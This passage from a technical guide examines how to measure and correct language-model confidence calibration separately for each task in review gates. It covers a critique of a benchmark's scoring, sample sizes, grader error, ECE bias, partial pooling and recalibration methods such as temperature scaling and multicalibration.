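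A third error is debatable. Flash answered that the Hawaiian alphabet has 12 letters, the traditional count. The answer is 13 if one includes the ʻokina, the mark for a glottal stop. Accepting 12 as well would raise the score before penalties to 91.6.

Regrading only the two names would bring Flash's final score to about 57 and shrink the gap between its two tests from 47 points to 31. The penalties account for 26 of those 31 points.

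Oliveira's argument that accuracy cannot explain Flash's low score relies on a result that the scoring formula rules out, which is that DeepSeek-R1 also got 8 questions right but scored 62. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same confidence to every answer, so it lost 30 points and must have had 92 before penalties. With 8 right answers out of 12, the best constant confidence is 0.67, which gives 77.8 before penalties and 47.8 after. A model with constant confidence needs at least 11 right answers to score 62.

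The same reasoning gives the probable number of correct answers for the other models whose confidence did not vary. The table is based on the assumption that they gave every answer a confidence of 100.

| Model | Standard deviation of confidence | Reported score | Right answers that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 62 | 11 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 62 | 11 of 12 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0 | 53 | 10 of 12 |
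| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 41 | 8 of 12 |

All four models lost between 26 and 30 points for flat confidence, and their scores rise with the number of right answers. Flash's confidence was no flatter than the others', but it came last because the grader marked more of its answers wrong.

Oliveira also recalculated the scores with nine combinations of thresholds to test how much the result depends on the penalties. The gap for Flash ranged from 30 to 56 points. However, two of the nine trivia scores, 32 and 36, are below the formula's minimum of 36.6 (66.6 minus the maximum penalty of 30). Under the published formula, the gap can range from 21 points without penalties to 51 with full penalties. If the two names are graded as correct, the range is 5 to 35 points. Varying only the thresholds does not measure this effect of grading.

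Some of the published correlation scores also differ widely from the rank correlations in Oliveira's audit of the same test. Flash's score of 88 implies a correlation of 0.76, but the audit reports 0.551. GLM-5's score implies 0.56, but the audit reports 0.122. Pearson and rank correlations can differ, especially if a few answers have unusually low confidence, but Oliveira does not explain differences this large. Sonnet's two figures nearly agree, at 0.52 and 0.542. Flash therefore leads Sonnet by 12 points in the published scores but is practically tied with it by rank correlation.

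### Differences between questions and differences between tasks

The trivia test can show only whether confidence varies between questions within a task, because a deployer would treat all 12 questions as one kind of request. Oliveira nevertheless calls it a measure of "cross-task" behaviour. The correlation test does not measure calibration within a task. The comparison is therefore not evidence about whether a model is "calibrated across tasks" in any of the four possible senses of that phrase.

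A proper comparison would use several tasks and keep the confidence scale, the prompt and the measure constant. The Probe changes all of these at once, and the scale alone can affect the results. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that, on the usual 0–100 scale, the three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of stated confidences. A 0–20 scale made confidence a better guide to which answers were right. The scale could also explain some of the difference between Flash's tests, since one used 10 steps and the other 100.

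The form of the request can matter as much as the scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence. One prompt requests a whole number from 0 to 100. Another lets the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. A model that believes it has a probability $p$ of being right expects $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above two thirds. The study finds that stated confidence changes with the format and should not be treated as a stable property of the model. If it were stable, it would match the model's choices to answer or pass.

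### Flat confidence on other questions

One of Oliveira's findings still holds after the recalculation. On the trivia questions, three of the eight models gave constant confidence, and Flash's was nearly constant. No threshold could have separated these four models' right answers from their wrong ones. This is a serious failure for a gate, regardless of how the penalties affect the scores.

The failure may be specific to the trivia questions rather than a general property of the models. Oliveira says that the result for Flash would be undermined if its confidence varied on a different set of factual questions. Larger tests suggest that it does. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models, including all eight of Oliveira's, up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from the exam collection MMLU, with a confidence from 0 to 100 for every answer. The four models with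 flat confidence on trivia all ranked their right answers above their wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.73 for Flash, 0.75 for the Qwen model and 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1.

On the questions that Cacioli classed as factual recall, the closest category to trivia, Flash had an AUROC of 0.765 and Sonnet 0.780. These estimates are imprecise because Flash made only 20 errors and Sonnet 17, but they do not show the extreme contrast found in the trivia test. Multiple-choice questions differ from open ones, so Flash's confidence may be informative when it picks from four options but hardly vary when it has to supply a name or a date.

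Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested Flash on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, without answer options. Flash's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, the highest of five models. But it was badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 88.9% and an accuracy of 65.5%.

In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved the way Flash had on trivia. Its mean confidence was 99.5%, its accuracy was 76.2%, and its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. On TableBench, a harder set of table questions, its AUROC rose to 0.72. So a model's stated confidence can be nearly useless on one set of table questions and fairly informative on another.

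When a model's stated confidence is flat, a builder may still be able to make a gate by measuring confidence another way. Voss gave the models each table in four file formats and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. For GPT-4o, this raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78, although Voss tested the new method on only the first 500 questions. For Flash, whose stated confidence already worked, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78.

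Newer models still have this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six models on judging which text a teenager wrote. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88, with a standard deviation of 5.2, so it was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better example than Flash of a difference between tasks. In the authorship test, its confidence was significantly higher when it was wrong than when it was right. On Cacioli's exam questions, it had an AUROC of 0.765, one of the better results for Google's models. The two studies used different prompts, so the task may not be the only cause, though both asked for confidence from 0 to 100. A deployer who tested a confidence gate only on exam questions would not have learned that raising the threshold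 could make the gate work worse for authorship judgments.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also finds that overconfidence depends on the dataset. It distinguishes between two failures when a model is asked for its confidence: giving a wrong number, and giving no number that software can read.

In Cacioli's study, the program that collected the answers recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for the open model GPT-oss-120B. In the first version of the study, the model's confidence appeared unusually variable and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. After Cacioli removed the artificial values, the AUROC was 0.80. As with Flash's Nobel Prize answer, the software around the model had caused part of the apparent failure. A builder who finds an odd result for one model should read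 some of the raw answers before concluding that its confidence scores are unreliable.

### How much the Probe can support

Oliveira calls the Probe exploratory and lists many of its weaknesses. None of the five tests met both reliability standards set in advance. The trivia test came closest, with 83% agreement among the human participants against a standard of 90%. The correlation test showed almost no agreement beyond chance, which casts doubt on the marks used to calculate the correlations. Oliveira also chose the penalty thresholds after seeing the eight models' results.

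Repeating the tests did not remove these doubts. Models with deterministic output returned the same answers to the same questions, which shows that the software is stable but not that the result would hold for other questions. An earlier draft reported a gap of 61 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap was 23 points with revised tests, and Oliveira withdrew the claim.

Oliveira planned a larger replication for the third quarter of 2026, with at least 20 models and 100 human participants. The penalty thresholds would be drawn at random from a fixed range before scoring, so that no one could choose them to suit the results. Grading names correctly and using questions from more than one task matter at least as much.

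### Composites that average unlike tests

Oliveira's criticism of composite scores is sounder than the evidence about Flash. The Probe's composite averages 15 results, one from each of the five tests and ten from repeat runs. Flash and GLM-5 have composite scores less than a point apart, even though their scores on the individual tests differ widely.

| Test | What the score measures | Flash | GLM-5 |
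|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Correlation of confidence with correctness | 88 | 78 |
| Epistemic vigilance | Accuracy in judging claims | 86 | 79 |
| Knowledge boundary | Exploratory; left out of the main claims | 72 | 81 |
| Calibration range | Brier score on trivia, with penalties | 41 | 71 |
| Reasoning-chain validation | Accuracy in judging arguments | 66 | 69 |
| Composite of 15 results | | 72.00 | 72.67 |
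| Gap between the two confidence tests | | 47 | 7 |

The close match between the composites depends partly on the repeat runs. A plain average of the five tests gives Flash 70.6 and GLM-5 75.6. Without the exploratory test, the averages are 70.25 and 74.25. Oliveira publishes all three averages and recommends none of them as a validated measure.

Even an average of comparable scores can mislead. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 benchmarks and found that some made models look more broadly competent than they were, because the models did much better in some subject areas than in others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of model pairs swap rank between science questions and questions about art and sport. In these cases, the average at least has a clear meaning, which is the share of right answers on a particular mix of questions.

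The Probe's composite has no such meaning, because it adds correlations, penalised Brier scores and accuracy rates. A 0.1 increase in a correlation adds 5 points to one test, and a 5-point reduction in the penalty for flat confidence adds the same amount to another, but nothing in the composite justifies treating the two as equal. At least two of the five tests do not ask for confidence, so a model could raise its composite by getting better at spotting bad arguments while its confidence remained useless for deciding which answers to send to human review.

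*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes the related mistake of combining or comparing percentages calculated over different populations as if they measured the same thing. The shared percent sign makes this easy to miss, as does the shared 0-to-100 scale in the Probe.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports its benchmark results by ability because its tasks and metrics were too varied for a meaningful overall score. Even that grouping would be too coarse for setting a confidence threshold for human review. Averaging each model's two confidence scores gives 64.5 for Flash and 74.5 for GLM-5, so both would look adequate. But Flash gave every trivia answer a confidence of at least 95, and no threshold could have caught its errors.

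## Measuring calibration task by task

To measure calibration across tasks, a builder needs a separate set of labelled answers for each task. Collecting and grading these answers takes most of the effort. The calculations are short, but some need hundreds of answers per task to give a meaningful result.

### Drawing the sample

The list of tasks should come from logs of real requests, since a product's specification may leave out things its users ask for. The builder then draws a separate random sample from each task, so that every task gets enough labels. A single sample of 1,000 requests from all traffic would yield only about 20 labels for a task that makes up 2% of requests. To get overall figures, the builder weights each task's results by its share of traffic.

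Each sample has to include answers from both sides of the threshold. Reviewers' corrections are convenient labels, but they cover only the answers the gate rejected, so they can't be used to measure selective error. Requests should also come from many customers and several days. Answers about one customer's documents tend to be right or wrong together, so 400 answers from 20 customers give a less precise estimate than 400 independent ones. Imam reports a margin of about half a point for his accuracy on 20,044 questions if the questions are independent, but warns that the true margin is wider because they cluster within 11 sources.

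The model version, prompt, options and confidence scale must stay fixed throughout the measurement. Yao and colleagues sent the same requests to gpt-6-luna on two different days, and the decision at the 0.9 confidence threshold was the same for 93.8% of them. When they reworded the question and option descriptions without changing the meaning, agreement was only 85%, so calibration needs to be measured again when the prompt changes.

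### Checking the grader

People can grade a few hundred answers by hand. For larger samples, developers often use a program or another language model as the grader, and the grader's mistakes distort every figure calculated from its grades. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The grader will mark 86.5% of the answers right, so the model will look overconfident by 3.5 points.

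The distortion is worse above the threshold, where most answers are right. If 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, this grader will mark about 7.6% of them wrong. A grader causes this kind of error when it rejects correct names because of their spelling, as happened in the Flash trivia test.

To correct for it, a person checks a random sample of the answers marked right and another of those marked wrong. Let $r$ be the share of all answers that the grader marked right, $u$ the share of those that really are right, and $v$ the share of the answers marked wrong that are right after all. Then

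$$\text{accuracy} = r\,u + (1-r)\,v$$

In the example, this gives 0.865 × 0.988 + 0.135 × 0.333 = 0.90, the true figure. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the grader's accuracy on right and on wrong answers and divides by a term that combines the two. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimator's intervals can be wide when the hand-checked sample is small or contains few wrong answers, and methods that estimate whether an answer is right from the grader's mark are more stable. Graders may be better at some tasks than others, so their accuracy needs to be checked separately for each task.

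### How many labels each figure needs

For each task, the builder calculates accuracy, the confidence gap, ECE, AUROC, and coverage and selective error at the working threshold. The confidence gap needs the fewest labels, because it is a simple average. With $n$ answers, its 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Brier}-\text{gap}^2}{n}}$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, the margin of error is about 6 points with 100 labels and 3 points with 400. In the two-task example, 100 labels from task B would give a margin of 7.5 points, barely enough to detect that task's 8-point gap.

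| Labelled answers | Margin on the confidence gap | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 0.070 |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.008 |

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model does well. A sample of 100 answers at 90% accuracy contains only 10 errors, and an AUROC of 0.75 calculated from it could be off by roughly 0.15 in either direction.

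To show with 95% confidence that selective error is below 5%, the builder needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ accepted answers would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. If one accepted answer is wrong, the builder needs 93 in total, and if two are wrong, 124.

Only accepted answers count towards these totals, so at 60% coverage, collecting 59 of them means labelling about 100 requests. A good gate can also fail the test by bad luck, because even if its true selective error is 2%, the chance that all 59 answers are right is only 30%.

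A small sample can make a confidence gate look far safer than it is. In the work by Yao and colleagues, gpt-6-luna's gate at 0.9 accepted 90 answers on 150 English requests, and one of the 90 was wrong, a selective error of 1.1%. On 1,000 other requests of the same kind, selective error was 5.1%. The two results are compatible, because an exact 95% interval for one error in 90 reaches up to 6%.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

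Chance pushes the accuracy of a bin above or below its true value, and ECE counts both as error because it uses absolute differences. A perfectly calibrated model therefore almost never has an ECE of 0. At 90% accuracy, with 10 answers in each of 10 bins, its ECE averages 0.07. For $N$ answers spread evenly over $M$ bins, at accuracy $a$, the expected value is approximately

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{N}}$$

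Fewer bins reduce the noise but can hide errors that cancel within a bin. With 100 answers, using five bins instead of ten lowers the figure from 0.07 to 0.05.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with a known calibration error and found that this upward bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models and matters less for badly calibrated ones. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports the ECE of a language model on random subsets of a 771-item dataset. As the subset size rose from 50 to 500 items, the mean ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.240 and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure is too small because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

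When a model is well calibrated, its measured ECE can depend mostly on sample size. Yao and colleagues measured gpt-6-luna's ECE in 51 languages and got values from 0.04 to 0.11 with 150 items per language, but from 0.022 to 0.057 with 1,000. A builder therefore can't fairly compare the ECE of a task that has 100 labels with that of a task that has 1,000 without first cutting the larger sample to 100.

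A simulation can show how much of an observed ECE could be due to chance. The builder keeps the confidence scores, replaces each outcome with a random one that is correct with probability equal to the confidence score, and recalculates ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECE values expected from a perfectly calibrated model on that sample. An observed ECE higher than 95% of the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes this method, which statisticians call consistency sampling.

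### Corrections and alternatives to fixed bins

Bins of equal width work poorly for language models because most answers fall in the top one or two bins. Roelofs and colleagues got less biased results from bins with equal numbers of answers. The drawback is that these bins become wide where answers are sparse, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). When a confidence threshold decides which answers are accepted, it also helps to put a bin edge at the threshold, so that accepted and rejected answers never share a bin.

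Another remedy is to subtract the error that chance is expected to produce. This is easiest with squared differences:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(a_m-\bar c_m)^2-\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The second term estimates the squared difference expected in a calibrated bin of $n_m$ answers. The result can be negative, which means only that the sample contains no sign of miscalibration.

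Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-sized bins and adds more for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. In the simulations, ECE-sweep did better than the subtraction method on miscalibrated models but worse on perfectly calibrated ones. ECE-sweep also relies on accuracy rising with confidence. If confidence is higher on wrong answers, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the authorship task, the method will probably stop at a single bin and return only the size of the confidence gap.

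Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins altogether. Their method fits a correction to four fifths of the answers and uses it to guess, for each answer in the remaining fifth, whether the confidence is too low ($s_i=+1$) or too high ($s_i=-1$). After every fifth has had its turn, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,(y_i-c_i)$$

If every guess is right, the expected value of this sum is the true calibration error. Wrong guesses can only lower this value, so the method does not overstate the error on average. Adding up the two kinds of answer separately shows how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence.

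To test the method, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 classifiers and simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Most methods that fit and score on the same answers overestimated it on 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Versions of V-ECE did so on 13% to 34%, and the default version's median estimate was 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins was about as accurate overall as V-ECE. The classifiers worked on tabular data and every test set had at least 915 answers, so it is unclear whether V-ECE is worth the extra effort with 100 or 400 answers from a language model.

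Cutoff calibration error, which *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) examines, bears more directly on a gate. It considers every possible interval $I$ of confidence and takes the largest imbalance:

$$\max_{I}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c_i\in I}(y_i-c_i)\right|$$

For the interval from a threshold up to 1, the quantity inside the bars equals coverage times the confidence gap among accepted answers. If the maximum is 0.03 and a gate has 60% coverage, the selective error in that sample is within 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05 of the error rate implied by the confidence scores.

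None of these methods overcomes the limits of a small sample. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, samples of under 500 answers reliably revealed miscalibration only if it exceeded 10 points, and detecting 2 points took over 10,000 answers. Those figures apply to miscalibration of any pattern. Consistent overconfidence or underconfidence across a task is much easier to detect because it shows up in the confidence gap, so a builder with a few hundred labels per task should check the gap first.

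### False alarms when there are many tasks

If a model is perfectly calibrated on 20 tasks and a builder tests each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tasks. For 20 tasks, this widens each margin from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02.

Yao and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare 50 languages with English. They resampled their items thousands of times, recalculated every language's difference from English each time, and recorded the largest deviation in units of its standard error. They set the margin for every language at the deviation that 95% of the resamples stayed within, which was 3.18 standard errors for coverage. On their 150-item sample, separate tests had flagged 37 languages for a difference in coverage and 2 for ECE. With the wider margins, 23 were still flagged for coverage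 and none for ECE.

The task that looks worst in a report needs particular care, because it may look worst only by chance. Among 20 perfectly calibrated tasks with 90% accuracy and 100 labels each, the one that looks most overconfident will have an apparent gap of nearly 6 points on average. Labelling a fresh sample from that task shows whether the problem is real. A missed problem lets wrong answers through, while a false alarm leads only to some extra labelling, so it makes sense to use the ordinary margins to decide where to label more and the wider ones to decide whether to call a task miscalibrated.

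### Partial pooling for tasks with few labels

A task with 40 labels gives an unreliable estimate of its own gap, but using the average of all tasks instead would assume that they are alike. Partial pooling is a standard statistical compromise between the two. If task $t$ has an observed gap $g_t$ with standard error $s_t$, and the true gaps vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the estimate for the task is

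$$\hat g_t = w_t\,g_t + (1-w_t)\,\mu,\qquad w_t=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_t^2}$$

The builder estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps. With $\mu=0.02$ and $\tau=0.05$, if a task at about 90% accuracy has an observed gap of 0.12 from 40 labels, that gap gets a weight of 0.53 and the estimate is 0.07. With the same observed gap from 400 labels, the weight is 0.92 and the estimate is 0.11.

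Imam's results for Zuse-27B show both extremes. Its confidence gap varied across languages little more than it would by chance, so the estimate of $\tau$ is only about 0.005 and a language's own result gets a weight of 13%. A builder could use one figure for all the languages and do almost as well. The gaps on his 11 sources suggest a $\tau$ of around 0.05, and with the same sampling noise of about 0.014, a source's own result would get a weight of 93%.

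Partial pooling needs enough tasks to estimate $\tau$, and three or four are too few. It also pulls the estimate for a truly unusual task towards the others, which could hide the problem the builder is looking for. The raw gap and the number of labels should therefore appear beside the pooled estimate.

### Figures for current models

Yao and colleagues ran their tests in October 2026, and their English results are an example of such measurements for current decision models. MASSIVE is the dataset of voice-assistant requests that contains the "hey siri" message. In XNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

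| Model and benchmark | Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 0.9 | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, MASSIVE | 1,000 | 78% | 0.040 | 59% | 5.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, MASSIVE | 1,000 | 88% | 0.036 | 75% | 3.6% |
| Perplexity Decider, MASSIVE | 1,000 | 88% | 0.038 | 78% | 3.6% |
| gpt-6-luna, XNLI | 300 | 82% | 0.09 | 68% | 11% |

gpt-6-luna, the model with results on both benchmarks, was more accurate on XNLI than on MASSIVE, but its selective error was twice as high on XNLI. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since 23 of the 205 accepted XNLI answers were wrong. The difference in ECE is weaker evidence because the XNLI sample is smaller.

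On MASSIVE, the three models have almost the same ECE, but gpt-6-luna sends nearly twice as many requests to reviewers as Perplexity Decider. Yao and colleagues recommend publishing each language's coverage at the working threshold alongside its calibration, and the same reasoning applies to tasks.

### A sample report

The invented report below covers three tasks at a confidence threshold of 0.9, for a deployer who wants selective error below 5% on each. The example limits the model to three confidence values so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

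| | Invoices | Product questions | Complaints | All, weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Labelled answers | 400 | 400 | 80 | 880 |
| Right at 0.95 | 294 of 300 | 204 of 240 | 38 of 40 | 94% |
| Right at 0.80 | 70 of 80 | 70 of 100 | 18 of 24 | 80% |
| Right at 0.60 | 13 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 12 of 16 | 60% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 76% | 85% | 88% |
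| Confidence gap, with 95% margin | −0.040 ± 0.022 | +0.100 ± 0.040 | −0.015 ± 0.077 | +0.005 ± 0.019 |
| ECE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.005 pooled, 0.059 average |
| Mean ECE expected by chance | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.052 | |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 | |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% | 50% | 68% |
| Selective error | 2.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Upper limit, 95% confidence | 3.9% | 19.3% | 14.9% | |

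Calibration errors on different tasks cancel when the tasks are pooled, which makes the last column look reassuring. The pooled ECE is only 0.005, while the average ECE is 0.059, more than ten times as large. The overall gap is also close to zero, and selective error is close to the 5% that a confidence of 0.95 implies.

The model does worst on product questions, where it is overconfident by 0.10 at every confidence level and 15% of accepted answers are wrong. Product questions make up 30% of the traffic but 70% of the accepted errors. Their AUROC is also the lowest of the three tasks.

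The model is underconfident on invoices, and the upper limit of 3.9% meets the deployer's target. Reviewers could probably skip some of the invoices they now receive, since 70 of the 80 answers with a confidence of 0.80 were right.

The sample of complaints is too small to support a conclusion. The ECE of 0.045 is no higher than chance would produce, and the margin of error on the gap extends from clear underconfidence to clear overconfidence. The observed selective error is 5% (two errors in 40 accepted answers), but the true rate could be almost 15%. To show that it is below 5%, the deployer would need 84 more accepted answers with no errors. At 50% coverage, that means labelling about 168 more complaints.

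## Correcting confidence, and whether the correction carries to a new task

Recalibration uses labelled answers to map a raw confidence to a corrected probability. In the sample report, the model was overconfident by 0.10 on product questions at all three confidence levels, so subtracting 0.10 from each level would calibrate it on those questions. Subtracting the same amount on invoices, where the model was already underconfident by 0.04, would leave it underconfident by 0.14. Methods that work better across different tasks need more labels or more access to the model.

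| Method | Labelled answers needed | Access needed | Can it rank answers better within a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all tasks | A few hundred from the usual mix | A confidence | No |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression for each task | Roughly 100 to 1,000 per task | A confidence | No |
| Predicted temperature | Labelled sets from similar tasks, none from the new one | Internal states | No |
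| Multicalibration | Enough for the smallest group | A confidence and the request | Yes, if groups divide the task |
| Trained classifier | 1,500 to 75,000 in the studies below | Internal states or text | Yes |
| Training the model itself | Thousands of questions | The model's weights | Yes |

### One temperature for every task

The cheapest correction is a single temperature. A builder tries different values on labelled answers and keeps the one that makes the observed outcomes most probable. When a question has two options, a temperature $T$ divides the log-odds of the confidence $c$:

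$$c'=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In the two-task example, the pooled answers are already calibrated, so the best single temperature is 1, which leaves every confidence unchanged. No other single mapping would do better. Whatever value it assigns to a confidence of 0.9, the distances from that value to the two tasks' accuracies, 0.98 and 0.82, add up to at least 0.16, so the average error is at least 0.08.

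Using a separate mapping for each task solves the problem. With two options per question, a temperature of 0.56 changes a confidence of 0.9 to 0.98 on task A, and a temperature of 1.45 changes it to 0.82 on task B. A threshold of 0.9 then accepts all the answers on task A, 2% of which are wrong, and sends all the answers on task B to reviewers.

Zuse-27B has the same problem, since its best temperature differed by source. A single temperature can also fail when a model's confidence errors all run in the same direction. In *BAS* (2026), leading models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but were severely overconfident in harder settings. A temperature high enough to correct that overconfidence would make the models underconfident on the medical questions. A shared temperature is more promising for a model like Jev, which was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets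 that Deußer and colleagues tested.

### A separate correction for each task

Platt scaling adds a second number to the temperature:

$$c'=\sigma\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right)$$

Here $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, and $b$ moves every confidence up or down. Temperature scaling always leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, even if 70% of the answers given at 0.5 are right, whereas $b$ can correct that confidence.

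Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Suppose a task has 50 labelled answers at each of four confidence levels, and the model gets 25 right at 0.6, 32 at 0.7, 30 at 0.8 and 43 at 0.9. Accuracy falls from 64% at 0.7 to 60% at 0.8, so the method merges those two levels and assigns both their joint accuracy of 62%. The corrected values are 0.50, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.86. After merging, no threshold on the corrected values can separate the answers at 0.7 from those at 0.8. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling, and with few labels it fits random variation in the sample.

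A correction fitted on too few labels can increase the calibration error. If the correction only shifts the confidence by the observed gap, its expected squared error is about $a_t(1-a_t)/n$, where $a_t$ is the task's accuracy and $n$ is the number of labels. Without a correction, the squared error is the square of the true gap. For task B, which has a gap of 0.08, correcting lowers the expected squared error once there are more than about 25 labels. For a task with a gap of 0.02 and 90% accuracy, the threshold is about 225 labels. Partial pooling reduces the risk for tasks with few labels.

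In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested isotonic regression on three open models and seven datasets. They fitted it on training data and applied it to each model's stated probability of answering a question correctly. The correction reduced the mean squared error in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement, from 0.467 to 0.027, was for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. But that model got only about 3% of the answers right, so a confidence of 0 on every question would have done about as well, with an error of about 0.03 or less.

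Yang and colleagues asked for the confidence before the model answered and compared it with an unusual target, the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. They call agreement between the two "capability calibration". If a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 samples, a confidence of 0.6 has no error by this standard, although its expected squared error against a single sampled answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

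This target suits a system that decides which model should receive a question, or how many attempts to make. A gate must classify a single finished answer as one of the 60 or one of the 40. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend ordinary calibration for judging a single response.

### What rescaling cannot do

Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps answers within a task in the same order, so any threshold on the corrected confidence accepts exactly the same answers as some threshold on the raw confidence. Resolution doesn't change either, because its formula uses the size and accuracy of each confidence group but not the confidence itself. Merging groups, as isotonic regression does, can only keep resolution the same or reduce it.

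If a model's confidence is higher on wrong answers than on right ones, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the authorship task, a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't fix the problem. Isotonic regression would probably give every answer the same confidence. A correction that reverses the order would make it possible to use a threshold for human review, but a builder should have strong evidence from fresh labels before using such a correction.

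When there are three or more options, temperature scaling can change how a few answers rank by confidence, because the top probability after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. The effect is usually small. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) applied temperature scaling to a model that sorts Amazon reviews by sentiment, and its AUROC was 0.858 both before and after.

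Applying a different correction to each task can still improve the order of the pooled answers. In the two-task example, all 2,000 answers start with a confidence of 0.9, so pooled resolution is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. After the two corrections, pooled resolution is 0.08² = 0.0064 and AUROC is 0.72, although the order within each task does not improve.

In the sample report, the model was right on 87.5% of invoices at a confidence of 0.80 but on 85% of product questions at 0.95, so the answers with lower confidence were more accurate. Correcting confidence separately for each task ranks those invoices above those product questions, and a single threshold would then accept the more accurate answers first.

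### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Correcting each task separately requires labels from every task, and a deployer has none for a new task when it first arrives. In 2024, researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab proposed Thermometer, which MIT's *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers* describes as a small additional model that predicts the right temperature for a task from part of the language model's internal state. After training on labelled datasets from several tasks, Thermometer works on similar tasks without further labels. For example, training on multiple-choice questions about algebra and medicine could let it set the temperature for questions about geometry or biology.

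Thermometer leaves the model's answers unchanged and slows it only slightly. The researchers also found that a Thermometer trained for a small language model can calibrate a larger one from the same family. They report that it calibrated models better than several other methods on multiple tasks. Soumya Ghosh, the senior author, told MIT that the goal was for it to work on any task, but "we are not quite there yet".

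In the two-task example, Thermometer would have to predict a temperature of 0.56 for task A and 1.45 for task B from the model's internal states alone. A wrong prediction for a new task would increase the calibration error. Deployers can't use Thermometer with a closed model that doesn't expose those states.

### Multicalibration, step by step

Correcting tasks separately also becomes awkward when groups overlap, because a Norwegian invoice would need one correction as an invoice and another as a Norwegian document. The algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handles this by making small corrections in turn:

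1. Start with the raw confidence and a list of groups.
2. For each group and each confidence level, compare the mean confidence with the accuracy of the labelled answers.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift the confidence of those answers by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group has a difference above the tolerance at any level with enough answers to judge.

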